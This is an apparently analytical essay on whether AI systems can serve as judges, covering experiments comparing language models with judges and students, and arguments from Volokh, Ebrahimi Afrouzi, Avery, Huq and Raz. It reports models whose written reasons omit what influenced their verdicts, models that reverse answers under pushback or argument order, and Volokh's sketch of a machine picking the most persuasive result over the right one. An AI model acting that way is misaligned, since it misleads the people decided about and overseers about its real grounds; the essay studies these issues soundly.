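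Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations and compared it with 91 law students who had decided the same case. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
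| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Overall, the judges upheld the conviction 93% of the time for the unsympathetic commander and 56% of the time for the sympathetic one. They also upheld it more often when the precedent favored overturning it, though with only 31 judges in four groups, some of that difference is surely due to chance. GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent and hardly at all on how sympathetic the commander was. Posner and Saran call this *formalism*, deciding by the stated legal rule and disregarding sympathy, policy and other outside considerations.

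Calling GPT-4o a formalist is slightly generous. Even when the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of runs. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a formalist could properly depart from it, but Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards affirming. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. Posner and Saran later reran the experiment on other models, the most recent being Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. In twelve of the fourteen reruns, the model decided more like the students than like the judges.

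Sympathy seems to have affected the outcome, but no judge mentioned it in the written reasons. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, a mistake GPT-4o never made. But when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, the commander's character did affect its verdicts, and its reasons never mentioned this either. So an opinion that cites only statutes and precedents, whether by a judge or an AI system, is weak evidence that nothing else affected the decision.

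### A car accident and two kinds of law

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested a newer model on a more ordinary dispute by repeating an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. A woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law, as it stood at the time of the original experiment, would cap the award at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

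Wyoming courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Legal scholars call this a *rule* because a specified fact settles the matter. South Dakota courts must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a *standard* because it calls for judgment. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both friends lived when the accident happened.

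OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time. Neither showed a significant effect of sympathy.

| Court | Kind of law | GPT-5 correct | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Rule | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Standard | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 |

"Correct" here means the answer that Klerman and Spamann fixed in advance. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one answer. The authorities in the case file let a court consider other factors, including where the injury happened and which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. Since 48 of the 61 judges decided under the South Dakota standard, the 52% figure comes mostly from cases in which the official answer is open to dispute. Under the Wyoming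 rule, the judges were right 77% of the time, although 13 judges are too few for a firm estimate.

The vagueness of the standard doesn't explain all of the judges' wrong answers. Of the 26 that counted as wrong in South Dakota, 14 rested on the same mistake. These judges thought the friends lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived when it happened. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably do better in court.

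Other judges may have wanted to avoid the cap on damages. About 69% of judges chose Nebraska law, which was the correct choice for only 54%. Posner and Saran suggest that the standard gave judges a justification for compensating a badly injured woman in full, though they accept that the sample is too small to be sure.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older or weaker models ranged from 92% down to 50%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was one of the two that scored lowest. It applied the law of the friends' home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. It failed the easier test despite being perfectly consistent, so an agency that checked only whether its system treated like cases alike would not have noticed the errors.

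The newest models in these experiments are about a year old, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced them. The newer models are probably at least as good at applying a stated rule to stated facts, so the claim that AI systems match judges at this task is plausible.

But both experiments supplied the facts. In the housing case, the legal test is clear, and the dispute is about whether the man is a lodger. In a conceptual paper, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) point out that training a model on more legal texts doesn't help it determine whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. A system also has to apply the burden of proof when the evidence is weak. If the agency must prove that the woman has a partner, a shared address and a joint bill may not be enough. A system that picked the more likely story would then misapply the law,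 even if the story were true.

### Whether a formalist is a better judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o is a better judge than the human judges, mainly because it resembles the law students. If formalism made GPT-4o better than the judges, it would make law students better too, which Posner and Saran think few people believe. Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

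This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because students could be better than judges at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable even if they are much worse at assessing witnesses or running a trial. It is also hard to see the judges' behaviour in the war-crimes case as wisdom gained from experience, because a man's guilt should not depend on whether he was rude about the tribunal afterwards.

Their appeal to legal realism is stronger. On the realist view, judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust or absurd, and the law develops and keeps public support partly because they do. The damages cap is a fair example. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment, and courts in several other states have struck down similar ones. A judge who strained to avoid the cap arguably anticipated this change in the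 law, while a perfectly formalist system would have applied the cap in every case until someone else changed it.

However, a judge who avoids a rule for the sake of justice seldom says so in the opinion. Posner and Saran think that language models learn the "official story" of judging from such texts, in which judges only apply rules. A system built to decide and write as judges really do would conceal its grounds, and Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that. The realist defence of human judges is therefore harder to accept for anyone who also wants stated reasons to be the real ones.

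Models may not be formalist by nature. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes five experiments in which some models' judgments, like people's, depended on a rule's purpose as well as its text. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), leading models reproduced ordinary people's judgments of reasonableness, including ones that conflict with legal doctrine. How formalist a model is seems to depend partly on the instructions in the prompt.

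### Reasons that barely change the answer

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o (2024), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases involved a conflict between a legal rule and what was just in the particular situation. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. Asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but it remained far more rigid than people.

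Requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. If the models in these experiments are typical, an agency that requires an AI system to give reasons will usually get the same decision it would have got without them. The idea that giving reasons disciplines the decision-maker may therefore not apply to AI systems.

One explanation for this result is that a model that writes a reasoning trace may have weighed the arguments before it is asked for reasons, so asking makes no difference. Another is that the reasons may only describe an answer the model would have given anyway. The order of the text can make the second explanation almost certain. *Silicon Formalism* asked for a decision and then a rationale, and a model that answers in that order has fixed its decision before it writes the rationale. Under either explanation, the reasons in the claimant's letter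 have not made the decision more careful.

Precedents also had little effect on the models, although GPT-4o did respond to precedent in the war-crimes appeal. The results may differ because Katz and Zamir used short vignettes, while Posner and Saran supplied a much fuller case file. Katz and Zamir's finding is closer to that of the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, in which models often kept the same verdict after the legal authority changed.

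If writing reasons doesn't improve a machine's decisions, an agency can leave them out without losing accuracy. But the housing claimant would still want them, so correctness can't be their only purpose.

### Writing a judgment and hearing two sides

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is much easier than writing a full judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the examination that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then write a legal analysis of a case in two hours. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, all from 2025, and the researchers built a system to look up the relevant law for them. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. The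 problems included invented material, wrong citations and weak arguments.

GPT-4.1 got every Wyoming case wrong, but its failure is weak evidence about stronger models. Another of the Polish results may stay relevant for longer. Karp and colleagues also had language models grade the written judgments, and the models' grades often differed from the official examiners'. If an agency saved money by having a second model mark its system's decisions, it could end up with a high accuracy figure that experts would reject.

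Judges must also be open to argument, as Fuller insisted, but the outcome should depend on the merits, not on who hired the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined how models handle this tension. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups, using the same models or others, acted as judge.

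Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so one that wins much more than half its contests is winning on the quality of its arguments and not on the strength of its cases. Suttle and Lillis measure the distance from half:

persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of contests)

If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won. Every set-up scored above 0. The table gives five of these scores as win rates for the most one-sided pairing of advocates. It also shows how often the judge picked a different winner after the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

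| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate won | Reversing the order changed the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

Suttle and Lillis think GPT-5 nano, a small model, looks the hardest to sway because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. Its reaction to a change of order supports their explanation.

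Human judges respond to good advocacy too, and a stronger advocate may win partly by making better legal points, so the win rates alone don't show that models are unfit to judge. The order effect is harder to excuse. The order in which the sides appear has no legal relevance, yet it changed the result in at least one contest in nine, even for the best models. These models still seem consistent under the usual test, which repeats the same prompt. When the prompt contained the facts and no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time.

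Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion, which is closer to an official arguing with a chatbot. They showed each model an argument against its earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the argument, and in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier answer, as a continuing conversation would. For GPT-5.1, including the earlier answer lowered the rate from 17% to 11%. An official who objects to a draft may therefore get a new decision, with new reasons, mainly because she objected.

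### When nobody knows the right answer

Many legal questions have no agreed answer against which to score a system. For these questions, researchers compare models with people and have to use agreement between them as a proxy for accuracy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. All the models' sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own were. This is good evidence that AI could reduce arbitrary differences between judges, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a machine that always gave the average sentence would get a perfect score. If the judges were all too harsh on some group of defendants, that machine would be too harsh as well.

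*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about what is reasonable or ideal. The questions included how many days the government can detain an immigrant in order to remove him, how many minutes a traffic stop should take, and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less, and models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

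They also tended to favour the government and corporations, and were closer to the answers of people who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research. They also used very short questions and asked for only a number, without reasoning, so a model with a full case file might do better. Still, the tendency to favour the government should worry anyone who wants an agency to use such a system, because the agency is part of the government and the claimant is its opponent.

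Greater consistency also has a drawback in such cases. When judges disagree about what is reasonable, higher courts can choose between their written views. Using a single model everywhere would settle the question immediately, probably without anyone deciding that it should. Speaking about close calls, Posner told his Chicago audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

On the research page *AI and the Law*, Katz suggests a broader set of measures for discretionary decisions: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. An agency could test several of these without knowing the right answer, for instance by changing a claimant's surname to check for bias, or adding an important fact to see whether the decision changes. Persuasiveness needs more caution, because explanations make people trust wrong answers as well as right ones.

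### Whether accuracy could replace reasons

Suppose an agency uses a system only for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a claim arrived before the deadline, and the system is almost always right. In these cases, accuracy can replace an explanation of how the system reached its answer. If the decision letter gives the deadline as 3 May and the arrival date as 10 May, the claimant can check both dates herself. She doesn't need to know how the model worked, or whether something other than the dates would have led it to write the same thing. High accuracy doesn't excuse the agency from giving her the dates, though, because they are the grounds for the decision and are easy to provide.

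A system can also have high overall accuracy and still be wrong in many of its refusals. Suppose 100,000 people claim housing benefit as single adults and 5,000 of them have an undeclared partner. A system that correctly judges 95% of the people in each group will rightly refuse 4,750 claims and wrongly refuse 5% of the other 95,000, which is another 4,750. The agency could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy while half of its refusals were wrong. Because the overall figure can't show whether a particular refusal was correct, a claimant who is refused needs some other way to show whether hers was.

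The agency also has to find out how accurate its system is. Appeals reveal some errors, but people are less able to appeal a decision when they don't know the grounds for it, so an agency that stopped giving reasons would lose some of this evidence. It could instead investigate a random sample of decisions thoroughly. That would be worth doing anyway, but it would correct only the errors in the sample.

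For discretionary questions, the accuracy argument fails even if a right outcome doesn't also need a right rationale. If competent judges disagree about the answer, nobody can show that a system is right 95% of the time, only that it agrees with some group of people. A losing party can reasonably ask why that group's view should bind her, and answering her requires an argument about her case.

The housing claim involves both kinds of question. An agency can check whether the man's name is on the bill, but whether the pair "live together as partners" is closer to the South Dakota standard. A system could be excellent at reading bills and still have no meaningful track record on the second question. An agency that relies on tested accuracy would have to say which part of the decision it tested.

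## Whether a decision-maker must understand, or be human

Suppose the agency tests every part of its system, and the system decides housing claims as well as the best officials do. Some people would still object, because they think a person should make such decisions whatever the results. Eugene Volokh argues that only the results should count.

### Volokh's test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that if a machine's opinions persuade expert readers as well as human judges' opinions do, it should be accepted as a judge. He calls his test the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. It works like this:

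1. The organisers give the same cases, say ten, to the AI system and to about ten human judges of average ability.
2. Each contestant writes an opinion in every case.
3. A panel of experts, such as ten retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them.
4. The system passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human contestant does.

The human contestants should come from the group the system would replace. A machine proposed for the US Supreme Court would have to match respected appellate judges, while one meant for a local court would face an easier comparison.

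An opinion persuades a panel member only if it makes her agree with the result. It fails if she admires its craft but would still decide the other way. Volokh prefers this criterion to correctness because experts disagree about which answers are correct, and a single expert may find several defensible. He also thinks that a persuaded panel member has concluded that the result is right, so she can't sensibly add that the machine is bad at judging.

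Volokh sketches how such a machine might choose a result. Let R be the set of possible results, M(r) the most persuasive opinion it can write for result r, and P the persuasiveness of an opinion to the intended readers. Then:

chosen result = the r in R for which P(M(r)) is highest

In the housing case, the machine would write the best opinion it could for stopping the benefit and the best it could for continuing it, then issue whichever scored higher. Volokh accepts that the published opinion would not truly explain why the machine reached its result.

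Volokh expects machines to become judges gradually. Judges would first use them to draft opinions. If the judges almost never had to change the drafts, a court could let the machine decide cases without checking each one, much as a law firm stops checking each piece of an associate's work after making them a partner. Businesses could agree to machine arbitration before anyone imposed a machine judge on a criminal defendant. He thinks the US Constitution assumes human judges and would need amending, and he would allow a council of people to decide the most divisive constitutional questions. His main practical worry is security, because hacking one program that decides thousands of cases would be much more profitable than bribing one judge.

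### What the test assumes about persuasion

Under Volokh's test, the agreement of a well-chosen panel counts as the best available evidence of merit. That is reasonable up to a point, since governments choose human judges on weaker evidence, such as reputation. But a human judge usually tries to get the case right, and a panel's agreement is a sign that she has succeeded. Volokh's machine searches directly for whatever the panel will accept, so it will choose a persuasive answer over the right one wherever the two differ.

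Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation. Their experience should protect them from emotional appeals, but it helps less against omissions. An opinion against the housing claimant is more persuasive if it leaves out the lodger's tenancy agreement, and a reader who has only the opinion won't notice. The panel would need the whole file, and preferably also the machine's best opinion for the opposite result.

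Ten cases would also be too few. A system that goes badly wrong in one case in twenty has about a 60% chance of getting through ten without such a mistake. A longer test would solve that problem but would not remove the panel's blind spots. Volokh concedes that when an opinion depends on predicting the effects of a new legal rule, success may reflect only the evaluators' errors. He also expects panels with different politics to choose different machines.

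For questions of fact, Volokh drops persuasion as the test. The contestants would study documents and recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later, and the machine would have to find the truth as often as experienced judges do. The housing case depends mainly on a question of fact, so the agency's system would have to pass this version of the test, and writing a good letter would not help it do so.

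### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants Volokh more than he asks for by supposing that a machine's decisions match a good judge's word for word. The paper describes a Martian so good at physics that he can predict, from the positions of particles, what a judge's printer will print. A "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from patterns in earlier texts. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as the judge would have done. If Tom asks why he should pay, the Martian can only talk about particles and the monster about patterns of letters, and neither answer addresses whether Tom owes the money.

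The argument runs as follows:

1. A judicial decision should rest at least partly on something that could count as a justification, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value.
2. AI systems base their decisions only on correlations, which can predict a decision but cannot justify it.
3. So AI systems should not make judicial decisions, even if they always reach the result that a good judge would have reached.

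The standard in the first premise concerns motivating reasons and is very low. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, and so does a tyrant who acts on a whim. The standard also applies only to some jobs. A newspaper could print the monster's market forecast in place of an economist's, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on a justification.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues, against Volokh, that attaching a persuasive opinion to a decision doesn't change what the decision was based on. The argument is strongest in hard cases, where the law may not determine one right answer in advance. There, an outcome counts as right partly because a defensible procedure produced it. If a court decides by weighing reasons, it can defend that procedure to someone who may lose under it. It would struggle to do so if it consulted correlations and added the reasons afterwards.

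The best reply is to deny the second premise, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim that every AI system, now or in the future, only predicts what people would do or approve of. The claim describes a filter trained to flag the posts that human moderators would flag, but it fits poorly with a model that is also rewarded for correct answers, because a model that learns to write working programs this way isn't just guessing what a person would have typed.

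"Correlation" may also describe the system at the wrong level. No single neuron in a judge's brain contains a legal reason, yet the judge can act on one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts this about judges but answers that a computer's statistics correspond to a judge's reasoning, not to her neurons. One can partly test whether a system is doing more than statistics by changing the legal rule and seeing whether its answer changes too. The evidence is mixed. In the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, models often kept their verdict when the legal authority changed, whereas GPT-5 always chose the correct state's law in Posner and Saran's car-accident case. The premise could therefore be true of some systems and not others, but the argument works only if it is true of all of them.

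A defender of the objection could say that GPT-5 tracks the rule without treating it as a reason. That may be true, but the objection would then be about understanding or consciousness, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says the argument depends on neither.

Volokh imagines two machine judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have written into it. Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and uses an algorithm to filter them against the precedents. Volokh would appoint whichever produced opinions that fitted the law better. The argument about rationales counts against Robby, but Hal, which refuses a late claim because a rule bars late claims, seems to meet the low standard.

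Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are also a problem for the objection, because they give no reasons for their verdicts. One answer in the paper is that each juror has a reason even if the jury doesn't state one. Another is that juries only settle facts, which don't need a normative rationale. But if the second answer is right, a machine could decide whether the housing claimant's flatmate is a lodger, and the objection would apply only to the legal conclusion drawn from that fact.

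### Understanding and experience

In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers. Bias, errors and secrecy are "easy" problems, meaning that people can at least imagine a solution. The "hard" problem is whether law made by AI could have the legitimacy of human law even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery mostly sets out other people's arguments that the hard problem exists, many of which concern understanding.

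Avery takes one of these mainly from the legal scholar Joshua Davis. It starts from the claim that hard cases require a judge to weigh values. To weigh values rather than process descriptions of them, a judge needs a first-person point of view. AI systems have none, so they can only imitate judgment. Avery supports the last step with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese uses an English rulebook to match incoming Chinese symbols with outgoing ones. Readers outside the room think he understands Chinese, but he does not.

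Experience seems relevant to the housing case. The law can't list every arrangement that makes two people partners, so someone has to use judgment. A judge who once shared a flat knows that flatmates also cook together, argue about the heating and put both names on the bill.

Volokh replies that claimants need wise judgments, whether or not the judge is wise. If experience leads to better decisions, a blind test should show that the machine's decisions are worse. A model has also been trained on thousands of accounts of shared flats, while the judge may have lived in one or none. If the machine's decisions are just as good, the objector has to say what else understanding contributes.

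The premise that AI systems have no point of view is also open to doubt. Avery mentions Daniel Dennett's suggestion that human consciousness may be a kind of illusion, and allows that an AI system might be conscious without anyone realising. It would be strange to make the validity of a benefit decision depend on a question about consciousness that philosophers have not settled.

A more promising answer is that understanding matters to the person being judged. Avery develops a theme from Pasquale's work with the example of a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. A machine could process everything she says and apply the rules perfectly, but a hearing is supposed to give her a person who listens, responds to her arguments and takes responsibility for the result. This is a good reason not to replace a hearing with a machine and still call it a hearing. It is a weaker reason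 where there is no hearing, as when an agency decides a housing claim from the file.

Avery's argument from public reactions is weaker. He imagines two identical apples, one of which nobody perceives as food, and suggests that an observer might reasonably conclude that it isn't an apple. In the same way, if people don't respond to a machine's ruling as law, perhaps it isn't law. But people can fail to recognise a real apple. Their reactions to AI also differ, so on this argument the same text could be law in one country and something less in another. Avery's own experiments found that identical rulings lost perceived authority when AI had helped, while *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a Kenyan survey, found that an AI law clerk's influence was seen as no less legitimate than a human clerk's.

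Avery says that whether AI can make law "remains unsettled." He calls for a new field of research, partly to find out whether the hard problem is permanent.

### Standing in the defendant's place

Some defenders of human judges avoid the question of ability altogether. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that people catch machines' mistakes to "wear thin" as technology improves. They rely on democratic equality instead:

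1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way.
2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
3. So a machine should not judge people, however well it would do it.

They call the first premise *role-reversibility*, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which gives her a reason to be careful and humble. Role-reversibility also makes the verdict a form of self-government, because citizens are judging one another. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

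Many human decision-makers don't meet the role-reversal condition either. A citizen who decides deportation cases can't be deported from her own country, and a man can rule on a dispute about pregnancy. If role-reversal has to be a real possibility, the first premise rules out every immigration court staffed by citizens. If it only has to be imaginable, it is hard to see why it matters so much. The argument is strongest in criminal trials, because almost anyone can face a criminal charge.

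In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversal serves deeper aims, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. One such aim is presumably to stop a privileged group from imposing burdens that it will never bear. A machine belongs to no such group, but the people who buy it and decide how strict it should be might, and they can be made to share the risk. For instance, legislators who let AI decide benefit claims could have the same kind of system decide their own expense claims.

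In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversal makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what mercy is. If it means leniency when the circumstances call for it, a machine can recommend it, and Volokh would let his panel score opinions for compassion. If it means that someone entitled to punish holds back out of fellow feeling, a machine can't show it. But that is a much stronger reason to keep people in charge of sentencing and pardons than to have them check whether a benefit claim arrived on time.

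### Someone to answer for the decision

If a judge decides badly, people can criticise her by name, a higher court can reverse her, and in serious cases she can lose her job. None of this would mean anything to a language model. If binding decisions require someone who can answer for them, and machines can't, it seems that machines shouldn't make them. Avery cites the legal scholar Bradley Wendel, who regards law as a way for people to give one another reasons when called to account.

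The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* adds what it calls the versioning problem. A developer may retrain or replace a model between the hearing and the appeal, whereas a human judge remains the same person throughout. On this view, an obligation to the losing party requires a decision-maker who lasts long enough to owe it, and an AI system does not meet that requirement.

But courts already review decisions without the judges who made them, who sometimes retire or die before an appeal is heard. An agency could keep a copy of the model that decided a case and run it again years later. Judges also bear less personal responsibility than the objection suggests, because American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their judicial acts. The losing party's real protection is that an institution must defend or correct the decision. An agency can do that for a machine's decision,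 and can repay the money if the decision was wrong.

So the objection shows that a machine can't be the only thing behind a decision, but not that a machine can't produce one. It remains serious wherever nobody in fact accepts responsibility. The agency may blame the company that supplied the system, the company may blame the agency's data, and the official may say she followed the recommendation. Avery cites experiments in which people tended to defer to AI in morally complex decisions and took less responsibility for the outcome. An agency can reduce this risk by naming, before the first letter goes out, an official who will answer for the system and has the power to switch it off.

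### Huq on a right to a human decision

None of these objections seems strong enough to rule out machines everywhere, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines what could justify a general right to have a person decide, which European data protection law partly adopts. Huq considers four grounds: greater accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are badly reasoned or treat people as members of a group, and harm to people other than the person being judged.

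Huq finds that none of them supports a general right. He would limit machine decisions mainly according to what the technology can and can't do. Within those limits, he thinks "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

Huq wrote about predictive tools, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, before language models could write a convincing judgment. Newer systems strengthen his argument about participation, because a claimant can now put her case to a machine in ordinary language and get a reply that addresses it. But they also make the question of reasons harder, because the reasons in a model's letter can omit what influenced the decision.

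Huq's strongest point is that a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee a good one. The housing claimant would be entitled to an official, but that official might be tired, prejudiced or three months behind. However, Huq argues only against a *general* right, so someone can accept his conclusion and still insist on a human judge in particular settings, such as a criminal trial.

### Raz on authority

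The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way to judge whether a person, or anything else, has authority. His example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should base her decision on reasons that already apply to them, such as what they agreed and who did the work. Once she has decided, her decision replaces those reasons as their guide, and they can't go on acting on their own view of the dispute, because then there would have been no point in asking her.

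Raz's central claim is the *normal justification thesis*. A person normally has authority over someone who would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by accepting his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz later added the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A doctor's instructions on a dose might satisfy both conditions, but a matchmaker's instructions on whom to marry probably wouldn't, even if the matchmaker were usually right.

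Neither condition requires the decision-maker to be human. If a machine checks deadlines more accurately than officials do, officials who follow it will more reliably pay the people they are legally required to pay. In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Raz does say that a directive must be, or be presented as, *someone's* view of what its subjects ought to do. A machine's output might not be anyone's view, but the agency can meet this requirement by adopting the output and presenting it as its own.

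The thesis is harder to satisfy where the claimant has better information than the system. Raz accepts that authority can vary from person to person, so a government may have authority over drug safety for most people but not for an expert pharmacologist. The housing claimant is the expert on her own household. If she knows that the man is her lodger, she won't get closer to the truth by deferring to a system whose only evidence is one electricity bill. The best reason for her to comply anyway is that disputes have to end, and they never would if people could overrule a tribunal whenever they felt sure. That reason applies only if the tribunal gave her a real chance to show what she knows.

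Even a machine that met Raz's conditions might lack *public* authority. Stephen Darwall (2010) objects in *Authority and Reasons* that someone isn't entitled to give you orders just because you would do well to follow them. The claimant might be wise to use a neighbour's budgeting program if it would manage her money better than she does, but the neighbour has no right to use it to cut off her rent. Scott Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that a democratic government's authority depends partly on its procedures, which a test of how good its directives are doesn't measure.

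Darwall and Hershovitz seem right about decisions that a state will enforce. Such a decision needs a law that permits it, a procedure in which the affected person can take part, and an institution that can correct mistakes. The people who run a machine can supply these things, even though the machine itself can't supply any of them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a related point that the law orders drivers to stop, and a red light only signals when the order applies. A legislature could give the agency's system the same role by enacting that a benefit stops whenever the system finds that two people are a couple. The legislature would then be giving the order and would have to defend it. It could easily do so for a program that compares dates, but it would find it much harder to explain why a woman must accept a machine's finding about her private life if nobody can say what the finding is based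 on.

### Two identical opinions

Suppose the housing claimant appeals. The man pays rent and has his own room, but he and the claimant were a couple three years ago, still eat together and went on holiday together last summer. Experienced lawyers disagree about whether they "live together as partners". A judge hears her evidence and dismisses the appeal in twelve paragraphs. A machine receives the same file and a transcript of the hearing, and produces the same twelve paragraphs, word for word.

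Each position has to say whether the machine's version deserves the same force, and each answer has a cost:

| Position | Does the machine's opinion deserve the same force? | What a defender must also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Volokh | Yes, if the machine has passed his test and the law permits it to judge | It binds her even if the machine chose the result because it was easier to defend |
| Wrong rationale (Ebrahimi Afrouzi) | No, because only correlations produced it | The judge's version is just as defective if she secretly tossed a coin |
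| Lack of understanding | No, because nobody weighed the values involved | The claimant is worse off even though she received the same answer to every argument |
| Role-reversal (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | No, because the machine could never be in her position | The objection would stand even if the machine had ruled in her favour |
| Responsibility | Only if an institution answers for it | The same text can gain force after it is written, when somebody adopts it |
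| Huq | She has no general right to the judge's version | She may have to take the machine's version if the machine is well calibrated |
| Raz | It depends on how reliable each source is in such cases | The same words can bind her from one source and not from the other |

Nobody in the table thinks the twelve paragraphs are enough by themselves. Even Volokh, who cares only about output, relies on how the machine performed across a set of cases. A claimant who receives one well-argued opinion from an unknown source can't tell from the text how much respect it deserves.

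The defenders of human judgment have the stronger argument in this case, but for a narrower reason than most of them give. When competent lawyers disagree, a blind panel may be persuaded by either result, and Raz's question about reliability has no clear answer. The justification for the outcome then has to rest more on the procedure. The claimant can be told that a judge heard her, considered her explanation and has to treat the next pair of former partners the same way. If the machine decides alone, nobody can tell her any of this.

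An institution could narrow the difference by rerunning the machine without the rent receipts to see whether they affected the result, and by requiring the machine to follow its own earlier opinions. If the judge and the machine then reached different results for two other former partners with the same arrangements, they were probably applying different reasons in the first case, even though they had written the same words.

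Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, ask what would follow if people discovered that the head of the US Supreme Court had been a machine all along. Anyone who thinks a machine's opinion can never be law would apparently have to throw out years of landmark decisions, including ones that other judges joined and millions of people relied on. It would be more sensible to keep most of the decisions and argue separately about whether the robot should stay on the bench. A tribunal that discovered a machine had been writing its rulings could similarly leave past awards in place, reopen the refusals and give the next appeal to a person.

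## What a person must be told in order to challenge an AI decision

*Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. The housing claimant can appeal, but she also needs time, perhaps an adviser, and a tribunal with the power to overrule the agency. Even these won't help her much if she doesn't know what to argue or spends the hearing rebutting the wrong point.

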